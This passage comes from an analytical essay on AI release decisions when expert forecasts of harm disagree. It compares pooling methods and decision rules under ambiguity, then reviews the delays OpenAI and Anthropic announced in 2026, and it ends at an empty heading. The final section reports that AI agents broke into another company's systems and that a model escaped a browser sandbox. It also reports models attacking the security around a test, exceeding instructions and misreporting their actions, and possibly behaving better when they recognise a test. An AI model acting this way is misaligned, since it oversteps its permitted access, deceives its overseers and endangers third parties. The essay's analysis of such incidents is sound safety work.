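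Without precedents or theory, a forecaster has only judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could justify trusting that judgement here, although a good record earns trust in many other fields. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and we can't tell from a record of ordinary forecasts whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

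Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters agree on 99 events in 100. The exaggeration would show up much sooner in a record of only one-in-a-million events. If someone forecast 1% for each of 300 such events and none happened, we would have good reason to doubt the forecasts, since there would be only a 5% chance of that result if they were right. Scoring can therefore detect exaggerated risks when there are enough comparable rare events. Extinction by AI has no comparable events, so this step of the argument depends on the earlier one about precedents.

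Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Some scoring rules also set an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to answer towards the high end. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such a rule rewards reporting the mean of one's range, whereas they would have expected something closer to the median. A decision based on expected loss requires the mean, so this incentive is not a problem for someone deciding on a delay. The bias in who becomes a forecaster is a more serious worry, and averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias they all share.

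They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. They also accept forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, because people can check those.

### Replies to the argument

Some forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is saying that its probability is low, but readers will disagree about how low. Numbers also expose inconsistencies that would stay hidden if a forecaster called every risk "very unlikely". Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a country's power grid, and they would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand after such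 an attack. Those last two estimates imply an extinction risk today of at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the first estimate.

This is a good reason for forecasters to write numbers down, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with it. They accept that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event, but they object to governments restricting people based on such a number. A number can help people think clearly without being good enough to justify those restrictions.

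Declining to restrict AI also relies on a judgement of probability, which is a harder problem for the essay's argument. One reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, likely to increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but asked why they should not also have to be worthwhile if it is high.

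Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their risk estimates, while their opponents do not have to justify theirs. They therefore set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. A government may adopt this rule about the burden of proof out of respect for liberty, but the rule is not evidence that the risk is low. If the risk is high, the public bears the loss regardless of who had to justify their estimates.

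Their demand for an explanation is reasonable, but a regulator may be able to meet it without defending a precise forecast. Under the first set of assumptions about a $1 trillion epidemic, it would have to persuade people only that the probability was above about 0.015%, not that the experts' 1.25% was right. The objection is much stronger when the threshold is 2% and the forecasts run from 0.1% to 5%, because they then fall on both sides of the threshold.

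### Forecasts about a single release

An extinction forecast for 2100 covers every AI system that anyone might build by then and everything people might do in response. Even if it were exactly right, it would not give the probability of harm from releasing one model now. The developer in the release case needs a forecast for one model and one kind of harm over a limited time. The developer can draw on some precedents, because earlier models are in use and criminals already break into networks. The lack of a suitable comparison is therefore a weaker objection to this forecast, though a new model may have abilities that all earlier models lacked.

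Near-term forecasts can also be scored sooner, provided that the question is clear. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which forecasters gave a 96% chance. The question defined parity by performance in graduate examinations, so a correct forecast would be little evidence of what AI could do in a workplace. The wording of a LEAP question nearly caused a similar problem. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released them.

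A forecast that can be scored soon may still reveal little about which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose the developer releases the model and the harm does not happen. The first outside group had given this outcome a 99.9% chance and the second a 95% chance, so it is only 1.05 times as likely if the first group is right as if the second is. It would take about 60 harmless releases of comparable models to get a result 20 times as likely under the first group's forecast as under the second's. The 2025 forecasts of biological risk have the same problem, because a year without a large epidemic will hardly distinguish someone who said 0.3% from someone who said 0.005%.

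Forecasts are more informative when they also cover the steps that lead to a harm. Before the release, the developer could ask both groups how likely a team of testers is to break into a realistic copy of a company network with the model's help. If the first group said 10% and the second said 60%, a successful break-in would favor the second group's forecast by a factor of six, and a failure would favor the first group's by a factor of more than two. The developer would have this evidence within weeks, without exposing anyone to the harm, but would still have to judge how much skill at predicting the break-in carries over to predicting the damage.

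LEAP already asks some questions of this sort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of the longest time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of 2026, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The horizon was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The result will soon show whether these groups still underestimate AI's progress, but not which group is better, because their forecasts are almost the same. The most useful questions for a release decision are those on which the groups disagree and which will be resolved before the developer has to commit.

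### Combining the forecasts

If the developer has to decide before it has any such answers, it may want to combine the outside groups' 0.1% and 5% into one figure. Forecasters call this pooling. The simplest method is to average them, which gives 2.55%.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The first group's odds are 1 to 999 and the second's are 1 to 19. Multiplying 999 by 19 and taking the square root gives about 138, and odds of 1 to 138 are a probability of 0.72%. The two methods fall on opposite sides of the 2% threshold:

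| Pooling method | Probability of harm | Expected loss, release now | Expected loss, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 2.55% | $255m | $228m |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.72% | $72m | $136m |

Delaying is better by about $27 million with the average, but releasing is better by $64 million with the geometric mean. The choice of formula therefore changes the decision, even though the forecasts and what is known about the model stay the same.

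Methods of combining forecasts give more divergent results when the forecasts are further apart. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%. Their average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

### What each method assumes

Averaging is right for someone who thinks one group has the correct probability but has no idea which. The calculation is then the same as for the developer, who splits its own forecast between 0.5% and 12%. A high forecast keeps much of its influence on the average. If the second group forecast 50%, the average would be at least 25%, however sure the first group was that the model was safe.

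The geometric mean is reasonable for someone who thinks that both groups are estimating the same quantity and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because the errors then tend to cancel on a ratio scale. But two groups are too few for much cancelling, and allowing for the remaining error raises the mean probability again. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny forecasts, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. If the first group had answered 1 in 30 million, like the public in the wording experiment, the average would still be 2.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.004%.

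The geometric mean does have the advantage of giving the same result whether the developer pools the forecasts before or after taking a finding into account. For the finding with a Bayes factor of 10, which raised the groups' forecasts to 1% and 34%, the geometric mean rises to 6.8% either way. With the average, revising the forecasts first gives 18%, but revising the original average of 2.55% gives 21%. The developer can make these two results agree by also giving the second group more weight when averaging the revised forecasts, because its original forecast had made such a finding more likely.

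Neither pooling method is suitable when the groups have separate evidence. If two groups both start at 1%, study different aspects of a model and each arrive at 5%, both methods give 5%. But each group has found evidence of danger that the other lacks, and combining all of it would give 22%. The developer should instead multiply the Bayes factors, and the result depends on where the groups started. For the forecasts of 0.1% and 5%, a shared starting point of 1% leads to 0.5%, and one of 0.2% leads to 2.6%. Before pooling, the developer should therefore ask both groups what evidence they had and what probability they gave before seeing it.

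Once the groups have shared their evidence, multiplying would count it twice. If they still disagree, the cause must be something other than the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann, which holds that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge among them. The paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The worried experts and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration seemed to start from different views of the world. Pooling their forecasts produces a compromise between those views but adds no information about which is closer to the truth.

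### Weights and the choice of a formula

Equal weights are an assumption too. The developer should delay if it gives the second group a weight of at least 39% when using the average, or at least 76% when using the geometric mean. A good forecasting record could justify unequal weights, but the tournament's results are little help with forecasts of catastrophe.

People can disagree even about how many groups to count. If the first group had worked as two teams that both reported 0.1%, the average of the three forecasts would be 1.7%, and the developer should release. Counting people instead of groups raises the same problem, because people in a group influence one another, and eleven people who do so provide much less information than eleven people who form their opinions separately. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own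 peers would change their minds.

There is decent evidence that pooling forecasts helps with ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. This does not settle how to pool the two forecasts in the release case, because the median of two forecasts is the same as their average, and few, if any, of the 38 questions resemble a rare harm from a new model. Adding the developer's own 2.8% as a third forecast would not settle it either, since the median would then be 2.8% and the geometric mean 1.1%.

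A developer or regulator that can choose the formula after seeing the forecasts can get whichever answer it prefers. Both should fix the method, weights and group membership beforehand, and publish the separate forecasts alongside the pooled one. If reasonable methods still give opposite answers, a single figure hides the disagreement that matters most, and the decision-maker may do better with a rule that uses the whole range from 0.1% to 5%.

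## Choosing when no single probability is agreed

A regulator given forecasts of 0.1% and 5% may have no good reason to prefer either, and every way of pooling them depends on assumptions that the two groups could dispute. The regulator can instead treat the whole range as a set of probabilities, accepting every figure in it as admissible and giving none special standing, including the developer's own 2.8%.

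Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, uses two urns to show that a single probability leaves out how much evidence supports it. Both urns contain only black and white balls. People have drawn a ball from one urn a million times, putting it back each time, and half the draws were black. Nobody has drawn from the other. The best single estimate of the chance that the next ball is black is 50% for both urns, yet many people would rather bet on the sampled urn. A set of probabilities can represent the difference, for example as exactly 50% for the sampled urn and 25% to 75% for the other.

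In the release case, expected loss rises in a straight line with the probability of harm, so most of the rules need only the two ends of the range:

| Probability of harm | Release now | Delay | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10m | $105m | Release, by $95m |
| 5% | $500m | $350m | Delay, by $150m |

The range extends to both sides of the 2% threshold, so the regulator still needs a rule for choosing.

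### The worst case

The most cautious of the common rules is to calculate each option's expected utility under every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead a person to follow this rule. In the release case, the largest expected loss is $500 million for releasing and $350 million for delaying, so under this rule the regulator should delay.

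The caution comes from an assumption called uncertainty aversion. Under this assumption, someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture is a hedge. Many people have such preferences, but that doesn't show that a regulator should.

Both options are at their worst when the probability is 5%, so a regulator following this rule acts as if it believed the second group. The result can be different when the options have different dangers. Suppose some experts think that a delay has a 2% chance of letting a careless rival take the lead and cause a further $10 billion in harm, while others think it has no chance. The worst case for delay rises by $200 million to $550 million, and the regulator should release. The rule therefore has no built-in preference for delay, though it may seem to have one if the regulator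 lists only the dangers of releasing.

### Weighting the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less extreme rule. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, gives its formula, which in terms of losses is

α × worst expected loss + (1 − α) × best expected loss

where α is the weight on the pessimistic end. For the release case this gives, in millions of dollars:

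Release now: 10 + 490α

Delay: 105 + 245α

The two are equal when α is about 39%, so the regulator should delay if it gives the pessimistic end more weight than that.

Hurwicz's rule uses the same arithmetic as a weighted average, but its weight reflects how cautious the regulator wants to be, whereas the weight in pooling reflects how far the developer trusts each group. A public body can decide how cautious to be without claiming to know who is right. However, nobody has a good way to derive the weight, and an official who wants the release to go ahead can choose one that allows it, such as 30%.

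### The smallest possible regret

The regret of an option, for a given probability, is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best option available. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, credits the statistician Savage with the minimax-regret rule, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Delaying has a regret of $95 million if the true probability is 0.1%, and releasing has a regret of $150 million if it is 5%, so a regulator following the rule should delay.

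This rule gives more weight to the cost of unnecessary delay than the worst-case rule does. If the delay cost $200 million instead of $100 million, the worst case would be $450 million for delaying and $500 million for releasing, so a regulator using the worst-case rule would still delay. But the largest regret would be $195 million for delaying and $50 million for releasing, so a regulator minimizing the largest regret would release.

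Under this rule, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also launch more aggressively, earning an extra $70 million but doubling the expected harm. At 0.1%, this launch would be the best option, with a gain of $50 million, and the regret of delaying would rise from $95 million to $155 million. At 5%, the aggressive launch would have a regret of $580 million, so the regulator would reject it. The largest regret from an ordinary release would still be $150 million, so by proposing the aggressive launch, the developer would make an ordinary release look better than delay.

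A regulator can guard against this by fixing the list of options beforehand and leaving out any it would never permit. It then has to defend the list as well as the forecasts.

### Releasing to 39% of users

Manski also questions whether a planner must treat everyone the same way. He imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills all who don't get the right treatment. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everybody or nobody, while one that gives each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either plan.

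For the choice between a familiar policy and a new one, he derives the share of people who should get the new policy if the planner wants to minimize the largest regret:

(best result of the new policy − result of the old) / (best result of the new policy − its worst result)

In the release case, "new" means releasing now and "old" means delaying. Releasing is better than delaying by $95 million at one end of the range and worse by $150 million at the other, so the share given access now is 95 / (95 + 150), or about 39%. The critical weight in Hurwicz's rule is the same because it also balances $95 million against $150 million. Splitting access this way lowers the largest regret to about $58 million, from $95 million if everyone's access is delayed.

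Partial release reduces the largest regret even if nobody learns anything from the first users. Learning from them, which was the earlier reason for a staged release, strengthens the case. Manski gives the example of a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Pupils complete 2.7 of the four years on average without the programme and could average anywhere from zero to four with it, so the formula assigns the programme to 32.5% of them. After a year, 90% of those pupils have completed their first year, which narrows the possible average to between 0.9 and 3.9 years and raises the share to 40%. The share reaches 100% after four years of good results. Similarly, if new evidence lowered the highest forecast of harm from 5% to 3%, the developer could widen access from 39% of users to 66%.

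Manski objects to the usual practice of putting the burden of proof on the new policy, because he sees no general reason to treat wrongly adopting it as worse than wrongly rejecting it. The minimax-regret rule gives equal weight to a dollar lost through either error.

### When partial release does not limit the harm

The 39% figure assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users exposed. The users who get the model now must add 39% of the full risk, and the other 61% must add only the reduced risk that remains after the delay. This could be roughly true of a model that gives bad medical advice, because the harm to one user is separate from the harm to others.

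It is less accurate if the first users keep using the model after the full release and so also add to the later risk, as in the earlier example of a staged release. The best share then falls to about 19%, and the largest regret is $78 million.

The assumption fails completely if one user can cause the whole harm, for instance by making a pathogen or by copying published weights for everyone else. A release to 39% of users would then carry the full risk but lose most of the benefits. At a 5% probability, its expected loss would be $561 million and its regret $211 million, which is worse than either releasing to everyone or delaying. Manski's example of this problem is climate policy. A government could set different emissions rules for different firms, but every firm's emissions affect the whole planet.

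Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, also makes exceptions for large fixed costs and for the moral objection that people in the same position should get the same treatment. If running two levels of access cost more than about $37 million, delay would again have the smaller maximum regret. As for the moral objection, a random draw gives everyone an equal chance but still leaves them with unequal access. Societies already accept unequal treatment by random draw in tax audits and jury service. A developer that picks its largest customers instead can't appeal to those precedents.

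### Higher stakes, more confidence

The rules so far use the same set of probabilities for a small trial as for a worldwide release. Hill objects that this makes people too cautious in small decisions. Someone who doesn't know the mix of balls in an urn might reasonably allow for any mix when betting $1 billion, but would be silly to do so when betting $1. He proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confident people should be in a belief before relying on it.

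To apply this, forecasters give several ranges, each containing the one before. The narrowest holds their best guess, in which they have little confidence. Wider ranges are less informative, but the forecasters are surer of them. Whoever is responsible for the decision then judges how much confidence the stakes require and uses the corresponding range. For example, the developer in the release case might report:

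| Confidence | Probability of harm | Is delay better throughout the range? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.8% | Yes |
| Medium | 2.2% to 3.5% | Yes |
| High | 0.1% to 5% | No |

Hill does not say how to choose once the range is fixed. A person can apply the worst-case rule to it, or require one option to be better under every probability in it. Under the worst-case rule, this developer should delay at all three confidence levels, while a developer whose best guess was 1.5%, with a medium-confidence range of 1.2% to 1.8%, should delay only if the stakes called for high confidence.

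Under the version that requires one option to be better throughout the range, higher stakes can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have delayed. If the stakes rise enough to require high confidence, the developer in the table goes from a clear case for delay to no answer. If the default is to release, the developer would then release the model because the decision was too important to base on a best guess. A more costly harm also lowers the break-even probability, which partly offsets this effect, but the harm would have to cost $200 billion before delay was better throughout the widest range.

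Hill's approach has the advantage of separating what experts know from how cautious the public wants to be. With a single range and the worst-case rule, nobody can tell whether a wide range reflects weak evidence or a timid forecaster. Under Hill's approach, experts supply the ranges and policymakers choose the level of confidence, which is close to Jeffrey's division of labour.

The UN's climate panel already reports its findings in roughly this way. Hill cites its estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that the warming is "likely" between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is "very likely" below 5°C. An AI forecasting panel could do the same if it explained what it meant by confidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* distinguishes three meanings: how reliable the evidence is, how widely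 reasonable opinions range, and how much new information would change the estimate. In an experiment with national security professionals, each affected their view of high-stakes decisions differently. The third matters most for a delay, because an estimate is a reason to wait if new information will soon change it, but not if nothing will.

### Options that work across the range

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes "deep uncertainty" as a situation in which the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND researchers use a method called robust decision making for such problems, including planning water supplies and coastal defences. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this method with the usual practice of planning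 for a best-estimate future. Analysts use computers to test each option under many combinations of assumptions, look for the combinations in which it does badly, and then try to improve the option.

The method can be applied by hand on a small scale. The sensitivity analysis gave high and low values for the cost of the delay, the cost of the harm and the effectiveness of delay. Combining these with forecasts of 0.1% and 5% gives 16 cases. Releasing is better in 11 of them and delaying in five, but that count is not a reason to release, because nobody has claimed that the cases are equally likely. The sizes of the possible mistakes are more informative. Delaying is at most $300 million worse than releasing, while releasing can be $1.95 billion worse than delaying. Releasing is a large mistake only when the probability is 5% and the harm would cost $50 billion.

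An analyst who knows this can look for an option that avoids the large mistake. One candidate is to open access on the developer's own servers while holding back the weights. With the original costs, if withdrawing access would avert at least 60% of the harm, then at every probability from 0.1% to 5%, opening access this way now has a lower expected loss than delaying. The two groups would not have to settle their disagreement, but they would have to agree that the developer could notice the harm in time.

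People can also disagree about values. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends starting with a wide range of ethical and factual views, finding which combinations change the ranking of the options, and seeking agreement on actions that do well under most combinations. For instance, a regulator might find that giving injuries to the public twice the weight does not change its choice.

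Robust decision making is better for improving the options than for choosing between them. If withdrawing the AI could not stop the harm, and no other option does well in every case, someone still has to decide how large a loss to risk in the bad cases. The analyst also chooses which cases to include, and may leave out a dangerous one.

### Better under every mixture of beliefs

Another approach is to act only when the disagreement wouldn't change the conclusion. In *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) do this without having to decide whose belief is correct. They judge an arrangement efficient or inefficient only if it is so under every weighted average of the beliefs of the people involved.

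Slides from 2012 by Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but to find out, they had to cut the pillow open and share the $50 cost of replacing it. In this example, each man expects to gain $55, but together they lose $50 whoever is right. Two AI developers that each spend $6 billion racing for a $10 billion prize, both 90% sure of winning, are in the same position unless the race benefits somebody else.

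In the release case, mixtures of the two groups' forecasts cover every probability from 0.1% to 5%. That range includes the threshold, so the test is inconclusive. It would favour delay if the delay cost less than $5 million, and release if the delay cost more than $250 million. It would also favour delay under the first set of assumptions about a $1 trillion epidemic, because the break-even probability there was about 0.015%, well below both forecasts.

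When the test gives no answer, the outcome depends on the default. The developer releases the model if companies may do so without permission, and waits if they need a licence. The people who set the default therefore make the decision, perhaps years in advance and without knowing anything about the model.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines this kind of test with the worst-case rule. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. A regulator could use the objective standard where it settles the choice and the worst-case rule elsewhere. In the release case, the regulator would delay but could not claim that the first group ought to agree.

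The test also assumes that the truth lies somewhere between the parties' beliefs. If it doesn't, a policy that is better under every mixture of their forecasts may still be a bad one. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) extends the work of Brunnermeier and colleagues to a planner who worries that the beliefs are distorted. Such a planner has some reason to worry about AI forecasts, since experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated how quickly AI would pass the tests they were asked about.

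### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People may all favour the same action for reasons that can't all be right. Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He objects to the principle that society should always adopt a preference all its members share, because the principle applies whatever their reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

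Mongin considers the problem especially serious when people differ about both probabilities and values. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of harm from the release at 0.1% but thinks the harm would cost $300 billion, while another puts the probability at 5% and the cost at $10 billion. Both should recommend the three-month delay. But if the first adviser is right about the probability and the second about the cost, the developer should release without delay. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a group of impossibility theorems about collective choice to this kind of agreement, in which disagreements about probability and cost cancel out.

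Agreement between forecasters can also be spurious, because they can reach the same probability for conflicting reasons. In an example from Hill's 2025 talk, Laura and Ray both see a 9% chance that an interest rate rise will have little effect on either employment or property. Laura thinks there is a 90% chance of little effect on employment and a 10% chance of little effect on property, and Ray thinks the reverse. Any weighted average of their joint forecasts is 9%, but if Laura is the expert on employment and Ray on property, the best estimate is 90% of 90%, or 81%.

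The same could happen with an AI release that would do harm only if the model had a dangerous skill and its safeguards failed. One team might be 90% sure that the model has the skill but give the safeguards a 1% chance of failing. Another might put the chance of the skill at 1% and of safeguard failure at 90%. Both teams would forecast a 0.9% probability of harm and recommend release. If the first team was right about the skill and the second about the safeguards, the probability of harm would be 81%.

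A regulator should ask for the reasoning behind each forecast before it relies on a consensus. Agreement to run a test is safer than agreement to release the model, because the test produces new evidence. Even if one group supports the test because it expects the model to pass and the other because it expects a failure, the result will help show which group was right.

### One extreme forecast

Under the worst-case rule, the decision depends only on the highest forecast the regulator admits. If 100 experts forecast a probability of 0.1%, the regulator should release, but if one more forecast 3%, it should delay. Someone who wants a delay therefore needs to find only one alarmed forecaster, and a developer has a strong incentive to get that forecaster excluded. The regret rule is also sensitive to extremes. Adding a forecast of 50% to the release case would reduce the share of users who get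 the model now from 39% to 4%.

Defenders of these rules can reply that a regulator need not include every opinion in the set. It could admit only forecasters who explain their reasoning and have studied the test results, and could settle these conditions before seeing any numbers. Hill's ranges also help, because an isolated extreme forecast would affect only the decisions that need the most confidence. These replies seem adequate for ordinary releases but are weaker for the largest harms, where the highest level of confidence applies and the extreme forecast counts again.

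More evidence does not always solve the problem. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) examines choices in which even perfect data would leave a range of possible effects, and finds that the worst-case rule then preserves the status quo whatever the data show. Laboratory tests of an AI model may leave such a range, because they can't show how criminals will use the model. If the top of the range stayed above 2% however well the model performed, a regulator following the rule would never allow the release.

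### Plans that change along the way

People who use sets of probabilities can also make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Suppose a model has exactly one severe weakness, which is A, B or C. There is a one-third chance that it is A, but nobody can say how likely B and C are individually. The engineers have time to fix C and either A or B.

If the engineers fix B and C, they have a two-thirds chance of removing the weakness. If they fix A and C, the chance could be as low as one-third, because B could account for the other two-thirds. The worst-case rule therefore favours fixing B and C. Before they start, a test rules out C. The chance that the weakness is A is now at least one-third, while the chance that it is B could be zero, so the rule favours fixing A. If the test had found C, either plan would have worked. The choice between the plans therefore matters only if the test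 rules out C, and the engineers could have predicted from the start that they would then change their minds.

A Bayesian with one set of precise probabilities would not make this reversal. The engineers could avoid it by committing to the original plan, but they would then ignore what their rule favours at the time. Hill argues that such objections have good replies, and that any remaining advantage for Bayesians in sequences of decisions is smaller than their difficulty with severe uncertainty. The reversal does not arise in the release case if both groups agree on how accurate the tests are, because the second group's forecast then stays higher after every result and so is always the worst case.

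### The case for a single probability

A Bayesian would reject all these rules and say the regulator should form one probability and minimize expected loss. Hill quotes the philosopher John Broome, who thinks the lack of firm probabilities is no excuse for abandoning expected value and advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values".

A traditional argument for this view is that people who don't bet according to precise probabilities can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Hill replies that this argument assumes everyone has a single price at which they would either buy or sell a given bet. If a cautious person knows only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and at least 20 white, they might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000. Nobody can exploit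 these prices to guarantee a profit, and there seems to be no reason why the person must name a single price in between.

The Bayesian can also point out that the regulator has to choose. If it delays, it acts as though the probability were at least 2%, so it might as well state that figure and defend it. This is a fair criticism of the worst-case and weighted rules, which in the release case lead to the same decisions as assuming a probability of 5% or some weighted average.

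The Bayesian position is strong for the developer, which has its own forecast of 2.8%. That forecast already allows for the developer's uncertainty about the model, and on it, delaying lowers the expected loss by $40 million. But a regulator acts for people who are divided over which of the outside forecasts to accept. Its own probability would be one more opinion, and those who disagreed could demand a justification, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The regulator could more easily defend a degree of caution that it had announced beforehand, because the public can debate how cautious to be without first agreeing on the probability.

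With the original costs, the rules lead to these choices:

| Rule | Choice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability of 2.8% | Delay | A probability below 2% |
| Worst case | Delay | No admitted forecast above 2%, or a delay costing over $250m |
| Weighted best and worst cases | Delay if the pessimistic end gets over 39% of the weight | A lower weight |
| Smallest regret, one choice for everyone | Delay | A highest forecast below 3.9%, or a delay costing over $128m |
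| Smallest regret, partial release allowed | Release to 39% of users | A harm that a single user could cause, which favours delay |
| Confidence-based, with the worst-case rule | Delay at every level of confidence | A best guess below 2%, if the stakes require little confidence |
| Robust decision making | Open access on the developer's servers and hold back the weights | A harm of which withdrawal would avert less than 60% |
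| Better under every mixture of beliefs | No answer, so the default decides | A delay costing under $5m (delay) or over $250m (release) |

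## The standards companies applied when they delayed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back AI systems in 2026. Neither company reported a probability of harm, so outsiders can't check the decisions against a break-even rule. Their announcements show what each company delayed, what prompted the delay, whether the company would deploy or wait if the evidence was inconclusive, and what would end the delay.

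| What the company delayed | What prompted the delay | Probability of harm reported | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release (August) | Tests that could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | None | Staff who want to proceed | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run (August) | A break-in by other OpenAI agents, and Astra's test results | None | Staff who want to proceed | Tighter security and more evidence of alignment |
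| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Tests in which the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | None | Staff who want to release | Meeting OpenAI's standards, with no date or test given |
| Anthropic: training of its next model (November) | No incident, but a higher safety standard | None | Staff who want to start | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, in January at the earliest |
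| Anthropic: general release of some new models (November) | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | None | Staff who want to release | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic: use of new models to research their successors (November) | No evidence about a particular model | None | After 14 days, staff who want to wait longer | 14 days pass |

Doubtful evidence favours delay in every row except the last. In all the rows, however, the company itself judges whether its evidence is good enough.

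### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that a different model, the unreleased Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal.

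OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level, and it used that standard only to trigger precautions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. The same standard would be a poor one for ending a delay.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test on recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI ended the delay and released Astra on 3 September, although the evidence that it was dangerous had become stronger since August. The release decision depended on the safeguards, and OpenAI judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

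OpenAI also restricted the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was not a good strategy. Restricting one dangerous use instead of the whole model kept most of the benefits of release. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

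OpenAI did publish some evidence about the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate per request fell by 79%. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time with Astra and almost always with Sol, a reduction of only 41%. Other safeguards, such as monitoring of suspicious accounts, would stop some of these attackers.

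OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the security systems around a test instead of doing the assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If there were 100 tests, Astra's result would rule out only rates above about 3%, and a model that recognized the test might have behaved better than usual.

The effectiveness of the delay, r, depends on how much safer Astra was in September than it would have been if OpenAI had released it in early August. Both comparisons are between Astra and an older model, so neither measures r.

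The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which gives a rough figure for L. If a delay cost $1 billion and removed half the risk of a $200 billion harm, the delay would break even if the probability of that harm were 1%. OpenAI may have thought the remaining risk was far below 1%, but "sufficiently" could mean 1% or 0.001%.

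### Pauses in OpenAI's training

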